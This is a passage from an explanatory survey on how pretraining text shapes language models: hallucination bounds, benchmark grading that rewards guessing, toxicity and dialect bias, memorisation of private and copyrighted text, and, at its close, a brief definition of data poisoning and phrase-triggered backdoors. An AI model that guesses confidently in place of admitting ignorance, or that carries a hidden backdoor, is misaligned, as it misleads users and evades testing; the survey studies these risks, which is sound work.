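It may also reject a valid statement. Suppose that a tenth of what the source produces falls among the rejected statements. If δ is zero, the model also generates rejected statements a tenth of the time. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that tenth must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can happen on only one outcome of the coin flip.

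### The birthday example

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked for a birthday that its training text never mentioned. They use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of these are the only one about that person. If birthday questions cover people in the same proportions as the text does, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that answers these with a date will nearly always be wrong.

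The full result has some correction terms:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that occur once, N is the number of statements, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ, with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues round this to a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least 20%. They also prove that some calibrated method can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

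The birthdays that appear once in the training text indicate how many others are missing from it. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it might remember all of them.

This result extends an earlier one by two of the same researchers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) covers models that write without a prompt and cannot say "I don't know". Its example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch reports that a calibrated model generates should be false.

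This argument applies only to arbitrary facts. A model can learn arithmetic from its rules, and most published articles appear in many reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic or references wrong. When models do invent references, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

### Calibration and the model that says "I don't know"

The bounds matter only if δ is small, which is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the model generates the statements above its threshold about as often, in total, as the source does.

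Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, where δ is zero. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by some factor, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. The size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, this adjustment can lower the loss, so training can still improve the model. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

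A model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated. If the text answers 5% of birthday questions with "I don't know" and the model always does, δ is 0.95 and the lower bound on errors drops to zero. A model that only recites random passages from accurate training text also makes no errors. In the birthday example, its δ would be about 0.20, because it never produces the new statements that would make up a fifth of further text from the same source. Pretraining trains models to predict new text, which both of these models do poorly.

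Not all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their result applies to base models that match their training text well.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control every fact. They first trained models that predict each word from the one before on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because calibration also got worse, as the theory allows.

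They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating some of the examples. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by around 40% in T5-Small, with little effect on accuracy, but that model's design differs from that of most current chatbots. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition, and early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8 to 10%. So the experiments support the link between calibration and hallucination, but it is too early to treat repetition as a remedy.

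### Does giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that even if calibration leads to errors, giving it up is not enough to avoid them. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training text. Since they assume the training text is entirely true, a model with an innovation rate of zero cannot hallucinate.

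The converse also nearly holds. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that |U| statements are missing from the text, and that nothing in the text indicates which of the missing ones are true. Then each missing statement has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true, so a model that gives any probability to one is almost certainly giving some to a falsehood. This argument does not require the model to be calibrated.

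By itself that is a weak conclusion, since most language models give at least a tiny probability to every possible string. The result about rates is more useful. For any ε between K/|U| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(ε|U|))

For example, if there are a million true statements and a billion missing ones, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the model's new statements are false.

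Under the assumptions Das and Srivastava make, the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala weakened as the training text grew and eventually became uninformative, so it remained possible that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps producing new statements of this kind. More text can still help by reducing how many such statements a model needs to make.

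This result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. "True" here means only that the source could have produced the statement, and the model is assumed to have no way of telling which statements missing from its training data are true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for a sum the model can calculate or a conclusion it can draw from known facts. In the paper's more realistic experiment, simple models generated new customer reviews, and innovation closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the judges were asked only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

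### How often a fact appears

Real models usually need to see a fact many times to learn it, whereas in the theory it matters only whether the text contains the fact at all. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this by counting documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

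The count is approximate. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues removed from C4 all the documents that matched a selection of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that had originally had many matching documents, it did much worse than a model trained on all of C4. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had only a few. The number of mentions therefore probably does affect accuracy.

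Researchers who extrapolated from the BLOOM models estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, so they doubted that scaling would fix the problem. Adding more sources would not help much either, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Giving the model relevant documents to read when it answers looked more promising.

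Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and had software check nearly 9,000 of them. They fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Quality measures how accurate the references were, P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps quality between 0 and 1. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the formula explained 60% of the variation. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family.

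S is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, which the researchers could not count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using models with public training data. Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training text mentioned a person or thing more often, and also when the text used the particular name in the question more often.

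Kalai and Vempala thought there was no statistical reason for a model to invent facts such as references. Smith and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In their account, a network has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other, and rare ones get lost. Their data fit this account but don't prove it.

### What cleaner text would fix

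Removing false claims from the text should reduce imitative falsehoods, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. But this would require checking whether claims are true, which rules about punctuation or vocabulary cannot do. There is also little direct evidence that filtering helps. In the TruthfulQA appendix, DeepMind's Gopher, which was trained on more heavily filtered text, did better than GPT-3, but it was also larger.

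Cleaning can't add facts that the text never contained, and it may make the problem worse. A filter that discards nine-tenths of a crawl also discards many of the pages that mention an obscure person or place. If five pages state someone's birthday and the filter removes four, the model sees the date only once and may not learn it. Deduplication raises a similar worry, and Miao and Kearns argue against applying it everywhere. Whether a filter does more good than harm depends on how accurate the discarded pages were and whether they mostly repeated well-known facts.

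Some errors have little to do with the training text. GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. The model reads the word as a few tokens, not separate letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out first. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task. Better models can fix them without any change to the pretraining text.

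### Grading that rewards guessing

This may not explain why finished chatbots still hallucinate. Post-training can change how a model behaves, and it does reduce the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If a base model is well calibrated, its probabilities already contain information about what it doesn't know, so it seems possible to train it to say when it doesn't know something.

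Kalai and colleagues blame these falsehoods on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than admitting ignorance. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know still has a 1 in 365 chance of getting the point if it picks a date at random. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

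This argument adds to the statistical one. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible details, and grading then gives developers little reason to train the habit out. According to this argument, adding a few special tests for hallucination would not change much as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know". Some school exams have used similar penalties.

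The arithmetic is sound, but the paper does not report training a model under the new rules, so it's unclear how much difference they would make. Web search reduces the problem, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

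## How do toxicity and social bias pass from web text into a model?

A model trained to predict web text learns insults and prejudices the same way it learns myths about broken mirrors. If people online mostly call plumbers "he", a model has to do the same to predict their writing well.

Training on uncurated web text can cause three separate problems. A model may produce abuse, such as an insult or a threat. It may associate a group of people with certain traits or jobs, which it can do without rude words, since a charming story can still make every nurse a woman. And it may work poorly for some people because it was trained on little text in their language or dialect. Removing abuse from the training text doesn't fix the second or third problem, and it can make the third worse.

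### From writers to probabilities

Bias can enter at every step between a person writing a page and a model predicting a word, starting with who writes and whom they write about. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) notes that Reddit's users, whose votes selected the pages used to train GPT-2, skew male. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographical entries are about women.

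A web crawler reaches only some of what people write. Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to, it runs from the United States, and Facebook blocks it. No public crawler can read private messages. A crawl therefore probably contains too many news and reference pages and too little everyday conversation, where people are most likely to write in dialect.

Collections of pretraining text can end up with very little African American English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used software to look for it in 12 public collections. The software detected it in 0.07% of the documents in C4, between 0.007% and 0.18% of those in most other collections, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

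Even these numbers may be too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents that the software picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the genuine examples were song lyrics, and some text that resembled the dialect came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of these texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. That figure is unreliable, because the three speakers agreed no more often than chance on which texts were stereotyped.

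Text on a subject can be plentiful and still skewed, as it is for gender and work. Thaler and colleagues studied Dolma, the public training text of the open model OLMo 7B. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the words for men and women that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Words for women were more common for only 28 of the occupations, with "homemaker" the highest at 85%. In most occupations, women's share of these words was also lower than their share of the US workforce, so the text exaggerated the imbalance before any model learned from it.

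Training turns how often words appear together in web text into probabilities, so a model can learn to associate plumbers with men without any explicit statement that plumbers are men. Anything else in a prompt that helps predict the next word, such as a person's name or the way they spell, also shifts the probabilities.

### Abuse from harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues measured how often early models produced abuse. They took 100,000 sentences from a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt, which models continued by up to 20 tokens. They scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher,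 and about 78,000 of the prompts scored below that.

Each model continued each prompt 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

| Model | Main training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (small version) | Pages linked from Reddit | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-3 | Filtered crawl, Reddit links, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 86% |
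| CTRL, set to general web text | Web text and other sources | 49% | 85% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia | Same model | 44% | 81% |

These rates are easy to misread. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would mean just under 3% per attempt. The prompts were also far from typical. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers deliberately drew half of their sentences from those with an overall toxicity score of 0.5 or more. At least 28,000 of the 78,000 "non-toxic" prompts were therefore the harmless beginnings of toxic sentences. A model that predicted such sentences perfectly would sometimes complete them with toxic text, as the original writers had.

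The models produced toxic text even without a prompt. For GPT-2, 33% of sets of 25 unprompted outputs contained at least one toxic text. All of these were base models from 2020 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant is abusive.

The classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic. Gehman and colleagues could trace the sources of only part of that text, by matching it with the public imitation, whose links they had. At least 272,000 of the matched documents came from news sites that fact-checkers rate as having low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 had been shared in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or restricted, including about 4,000 from WhiteRights. Pages from these communities scored as toxic considerably more often than others, though a page is not necessarily hateful because someone posted it there.

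An experiment gives better evidence that the text was the cause. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents with low toxicity scores, and its toxicity rate for non-toxic prompts fell from 47% to 22%. Further training on toxic documents raised the rate to 77%. Toxicity can also come from sources other than the web. GPT-1 learned from books and had the highest rates of all, which they attribute to the high toxicity of those books.

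All these results depend on the classifier. When three of the researchers scored 100 web documents themselves, their judgements correlated with its scores at 0.83, but for 100 texts written by GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.65. Classifiers of this type rely heavily on swear words and on words for minority groups, so they give sentences such as "I'm a gay man" toxicity scores that are too high. They also score African American English too high, so filtering with them can remove harmless text in that dialect. They also miss prejudice expressed in polite language.

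### Prejudice that dialect triggers

OpenAI reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that GPT-2 associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. In tests like this, researchers name a group and check which words the model associates with it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues instead changed only how a person wrote, without mentioning race, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

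In one of their pairs of sentences, the speaker is happy to wake up from a bad dream "cus they be feelin too real". The other sentence has the same meaning but is in standard American English. The researchers put each into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. For the word "lazy", the comparison is

log [ p(lazy | African American English) / p(lazy | standard English) ]

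averaged over many texts. A positive result means that the model associates laziness more with the dialect. They used 2,019 tweets with translations, as well as unpaired tweets, and tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it text in African American English instead, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

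The paper describes these hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the human figures come from surveys between 1933 and 2012 that named African Americans as the group to describe. People might also have looked worse in a test that hid its purpose. Comparing GPT-4's two sets of answers with each other avoids this problem.

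A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, also describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, but the results show that the associations can affect a model's decisions as well as its descriptions of people.

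Neither larger models nor human feedback solved the problem. Within the families that came in several sizes, larger models were better at predicting African American English and less prejudiced when the prompt named African Americans, but more prejudiced when only the dialect gave a hint. To study feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings. They scored the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

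| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The feedback improved what the model said about the group but did not significantly change its prejudice against the dialect. The gap between the two kinds of answer more than doubled, which is why the paper says that feedback makes the discrepancy worse.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and remove much of it through filtering and feedback, but that nobody removes subtler material such as parodies of how Black Americans speak. Standard tests have a similar gap. For example, one of Anthropic's safety reports includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in which most questions state the group of the people they describe. A model could do well on this benchmark and still treat two job applicants differently because of their grammar.

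### Newer models and other dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, by having them compare a writer of standard German with a writer of one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian. The texts were 350 Wikipedia articles in dialect and their standard German translations. In one task the models assigned adjectives to the writers, and in another they recommended, for example, which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

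Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with adjectives such as "uneducated" and 0.91 for recommending jobs, where it made the stereotyped choice about 95% of the time. These scores measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. Because the model had to choose between two writers, a slight but consistent preference would produce the maximum score. Even a slight preference would still put job applicants at a disadvantage if such a system assessed them.

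As in the earlier study, bias increased with model size. When the models saw dialect text and had to make a recommendation, the larger model of a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference. Bui and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models have learned more about the world, including its subtle prejudices. This fits with next-token training, which rewards a model for using small cues in the text, including those that prejudiced writers respond to.

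In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues returned to the tweets in African American English. They had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one of OpenAI's small GPT-4 models rate each tweet for 12 traits on a scale of 1 to 5. They measured bias with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

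When the models rated each tweet alone, the values for articulateness were between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English. When they saw both versions of a tweet together, the differences mostly grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average rose by about half. Several other versions of Llama showed no consistent increase. The increase matters when a model compares people directly, as in ranking job applicants.

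Some of this may be a judgement about style. The models rated the tweets, not their writers, and the largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. One could call a slangy tweet less sophisticated without thinking less of the person who wrote it. The lower ratings for intelligence are harder to defend, since the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning.

Both of these newer studies found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found little open prejudice. The results may not conflict, because the 2024 study named African Americans, while the later ones named a way of writing. Developers take care over how models treat African Americans, so post-training may have taught the models to be careful about the group but not the dialect. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, and the tests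 would be worth repeating on those.

### Languages with little text

Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it, so prejudice and poor understanding don't always occur together. For many languages, the main problem is that models have almost no text to learn from. Less than 2% of the training dataset Dolma, for instance, is in languages other than English.

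Nyalang (2026), in *NE-BERT*, built a model for nine languages of Northeast India from about 8.3 million sentences, including some in Hindi and English. The data had 1,002 sentences in Pnar and 2,463 in Kokborok, two of the nine languages. At 15 words a sentence, a person could read all the Pnar text in about an hour.

Two existing models for Indian languages did much worse on the nine, with perplexities averaging 16 and 7.6 times NE-BERT's. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it's roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The exact ratios may be somewhat misleading, because perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens.

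Developers build a model's vocabulary from the text they have, so words in languages that are rare in that text break into more fragments, or tokens, than English words do. An older multilingual model called mBERT needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as NE-BERT for the same text. The extra tokens increase the computing needed for every sentence, and the model has to piece meanings together from fragments.

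Nyalang improved matters by designing a new vocabulary and training the model, NE-BERT, on the smallest languages far more often than their share of the text would warrant. This worked because someone knew which languages were missing and looked for them. But NE-BERT is a specialised model that fills in and analyses text, and its practical tests covered only part-of-speech labelling in three of the languages. The results don't show that a chatbot could learn to converse in Pnar from a thousand sentences.

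### Does more text bring more diversity?

The best-known argument that more web text does not mean more diverse text comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They point out that access to the internet is uneven, that harassment drives some people off the platforms where developers gather text, that crawlers favour well-connected sites, and that word filters remove the writing of some minorities along with abuse. Each of these favours people who already have the most influence, so gathering more text in the same way does not correct the imbalance. They recommend that developers choose text deliberately and collect no more than they can document.

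Critics can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because showing that size does not ensure diversity does not show that a large collection is worse than a small one. A small scrape has the same skew, and a hand-picked library has the skew of whoever picked it. A larger collection also includes more text from groups that write little. For example, software used by Deas and colleagues labelled about 2,700 documents as African American English in OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's Reddit-based collection, and about 280,000 in the much larger C4. The highest share, 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, which had relatively little filtering.

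Bender and colleagues are partly discussing a different harm from their critics. How well a model handles a dialect depends largely on how much text in that dialect it is trained on, so a bigger collection helps. Stereotyping depends on the ratio of prejudiced to fair sentences. If a collection grows tenfold but that ratio stays the same, so do the probabilities that minimise the loss. Bender and colleagues are therefore right that size won't remove prejudice, but their critics are right that keeping collections small would leave even less text in some people's dialects.

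The mixture may also get worse as a collection grows. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two collections of captioned images from Common Crawl. Developers use these collections to train systems such as image generators. A hate speech classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-caption pairs, and 0.344% of 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en, which has 2 billion. Even at the smallest increase the margins of error allow, the share rose by about 12%.

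The larger collection did have a higher share of flagged captions, but its size may not be the reason. The researchers estimate that the number of flagged captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million. LAION's makers keep a caption only if software finds that it matches its image well enough, and they lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues note this change and add that the larger scrape may have reached into worse parts of Common Crawl. Captions also differ from whole web pages, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the training text of language models. It does show that we shouldn't assume the share stays constant as a collection grows.

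### Copying bias or enlarging it

A model copies a bias if its output is as skewed as its training text, and enlarges it if the output is more skewed. The training loss favours copying, but enlargement can still happen when the model is used. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%, matching its training text. Software that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time. Lowering the temperature, a common sampling setting, to 0.7 has a milder effect, raising the share of "he" to about 83%. Similarly, any system that has to choose one candidate can turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

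OLMo and its training text are both public, so researchers can compare the model's output directly with the text it learned from. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million texts about the 220 occupations, using the base model and two versions with post-training. They scored how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The score averaged 0.25 in the training text (a 75 to 25 split) and 0.35 in the base model's output (85 to 15). Occupations with few women in the training text also had few in the output. Changing the temperature and similar settings made little difference, so they don't explain the increase.

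The counting method might explain why the model's output looked more skewed than its training text. For the training text, the researchers counted how often gendered words occurred alongside each job. For the output, they counted whole texts and excluded any that mentioned both men and women. If a model copied a 75 to 25 split between men and women exactly and wrote about two people in each text, about 56% of its texts would mention only men and 6% only women. Excluding the mixed texts would make the split look like 90 to 10. Real outputs are less tidy, but the example shows that exact copying could look like amplification. The study is good evidence that the base model reproduced the pattern in its training text, but weaker evidence that it made the pattern stronger.

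Other work suggests that models learn general biases from their training data rather than copying it word by word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) looked at speech translation systems that have to choose a grammatical gender for words describing the speaker. None of them closely followed the more frequent gender for each word in their training data, as they would if they simply copied. The study concludes that the systems had picked up a broader preference for masculine forms from the data as a whole. A general preference like this could increase the bias for some words and reduce it for others.

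Researchers could settle more of this by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. *Pythia* (2023) describes such an experiment on a family of open models. The researchers repeated parts of pretraining with the genders in the text swapped, to test whether the text influences bias. To tell whether a model copies the bias in its text or enlarges it, they would have to train on text with several known gender proportions and count genders the same way in the output as in the text.

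Post-training can shift a model's gender bias toward women. Both post-trained versions of OLMo wrote about women more often than the base model did, and one over-represented women in most occupations. That version had the same bias score as the training text, 0.25, but mostly because it over-represented women rather than men. The jobs that people stereotypically associate with men still gained the fewest women.

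## What else enters a model when nobody reads its training text?

Someone reading a web page could spot an insult and perhaps a false claim, but other problems aren't visible on any single page. An advert becomes a problem when a collection contains 60,000 copies of it, and a paragraph from a pirated novel looks like good prose. Unread text also brings in personal details, pages written to tamper with models, and a growing amount of text generated by earlier models.

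### Repeated text

Each copy of a passage in the training text makes a model more likely to predict it. One copy usually has little effect, but many copies can bring the probability of every token close to 100%, and then the model can recite the whole passage. The probabilities have to be that high because the chance of reciting a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model completes a given 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time if each token has a probability of 90%, and about 60% of the time if each has a probability of 99%.

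C4's cleaning rules kept only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences, but in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that the dataset still contained 61,036 copies of a garbled 61-word passage about wedding designs. Many other duplicates came from templates, such as flight adverts that differed only in the cities and dates. The largest group of near-identical documents had 250,933 members. About 7% of C4's tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared more than once.

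To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that occurred word for word in the training text:

| Training text | Copied after one epoch | Copied after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
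| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut copying at least tenfold after one epoch and six- to ninefold after two. It did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and it made them better at predicting some of it. It also makes tests fairer, because nearly 5% of the C4 documents set aside for testing had a near-duplicate in the training text, and a model could score well on those by repeating memorized text.

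Some memorisation remains after deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same three models and suggests that the software missed some copies, since no single definition of a duplicate covers every variant. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a finding that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Larger models also need fewer repeats to memorise a text, according to research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025).

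This is consistent with the evidence that training on a whole collection up to four times works well, because extra epochs repeat everything equally, whereas duplicates repeat a few passages thousands of times. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which repeating a small part of the data made models worse at predicting new text.

### Private and copyrighted text

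A model has memorised a passage if its parameters store it in some form. Researchers usually test for this by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for good evidence as 50 tokens in a row, about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases, or the model may have taken the wording from the prompt.

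The choice of minimum match length can change the result greatly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper Cooper was criticising, reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some books after further training. It counted matches as short as five words and pooled them from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine, but argues that the percentages are not valid evidence of memorisation.

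Models can reveal personal details in the same way. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study that recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, and they note that such methods can extract sensitive data, including valid phone numbers and chat usernames. Details that appear on only one page are probably safer. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that most training text leaves no detectable verbatim trace, and that apparent memorisation after a single exposure often turns out to be a model filling in a familiar template. But contact details in a website's footer may appear on every page, and deduplicating the text does not justify leaving passwords or medical records in it.

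The most thorough measurements of how much models memorise books come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the whole book. This shows how much of a particular book a model has memorised, whereas earlier studies mostly reported averages over a whole collection.

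The researchers tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Books3 was not part of a web crawl. Some developers chose to add the whole collection to their training data, without selecting individual books.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. About 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that it would complete with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% in passages with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, the share at the 1% threshold was 0.4%. Given only the Harry Potter book's opening words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Yet it could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, so an average is a poor guide to how much of any one author's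 work it memorised.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether a good model could produce such passages by chance, using a novel published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

Models probably memorise some books more than others partly because copies of the text appear elsewhere on the web. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that one of the test books quoted. A model can therefore memorise widely quoted text from a web crawl alone. Training choices matter too, since Llama models memorised more than similarly sized models from other developers, even for books that all of them had probably seen.

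Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their attempts on various models recovered 10% of a book or less.

Cooper and colleagues argue that a model may legally be a copy of a book it has memorised. They also think the results vary too much between books for one lawsuit to cover all authors. Both conclusions follow fairly naturally from the measurements, but courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a copy.

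### Planted text

Anyone can publish a web page in the hope that a crawler will collect it and a model will learn from it. Doing this to corrupt a model is called data poisoning. One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't include the phrase.

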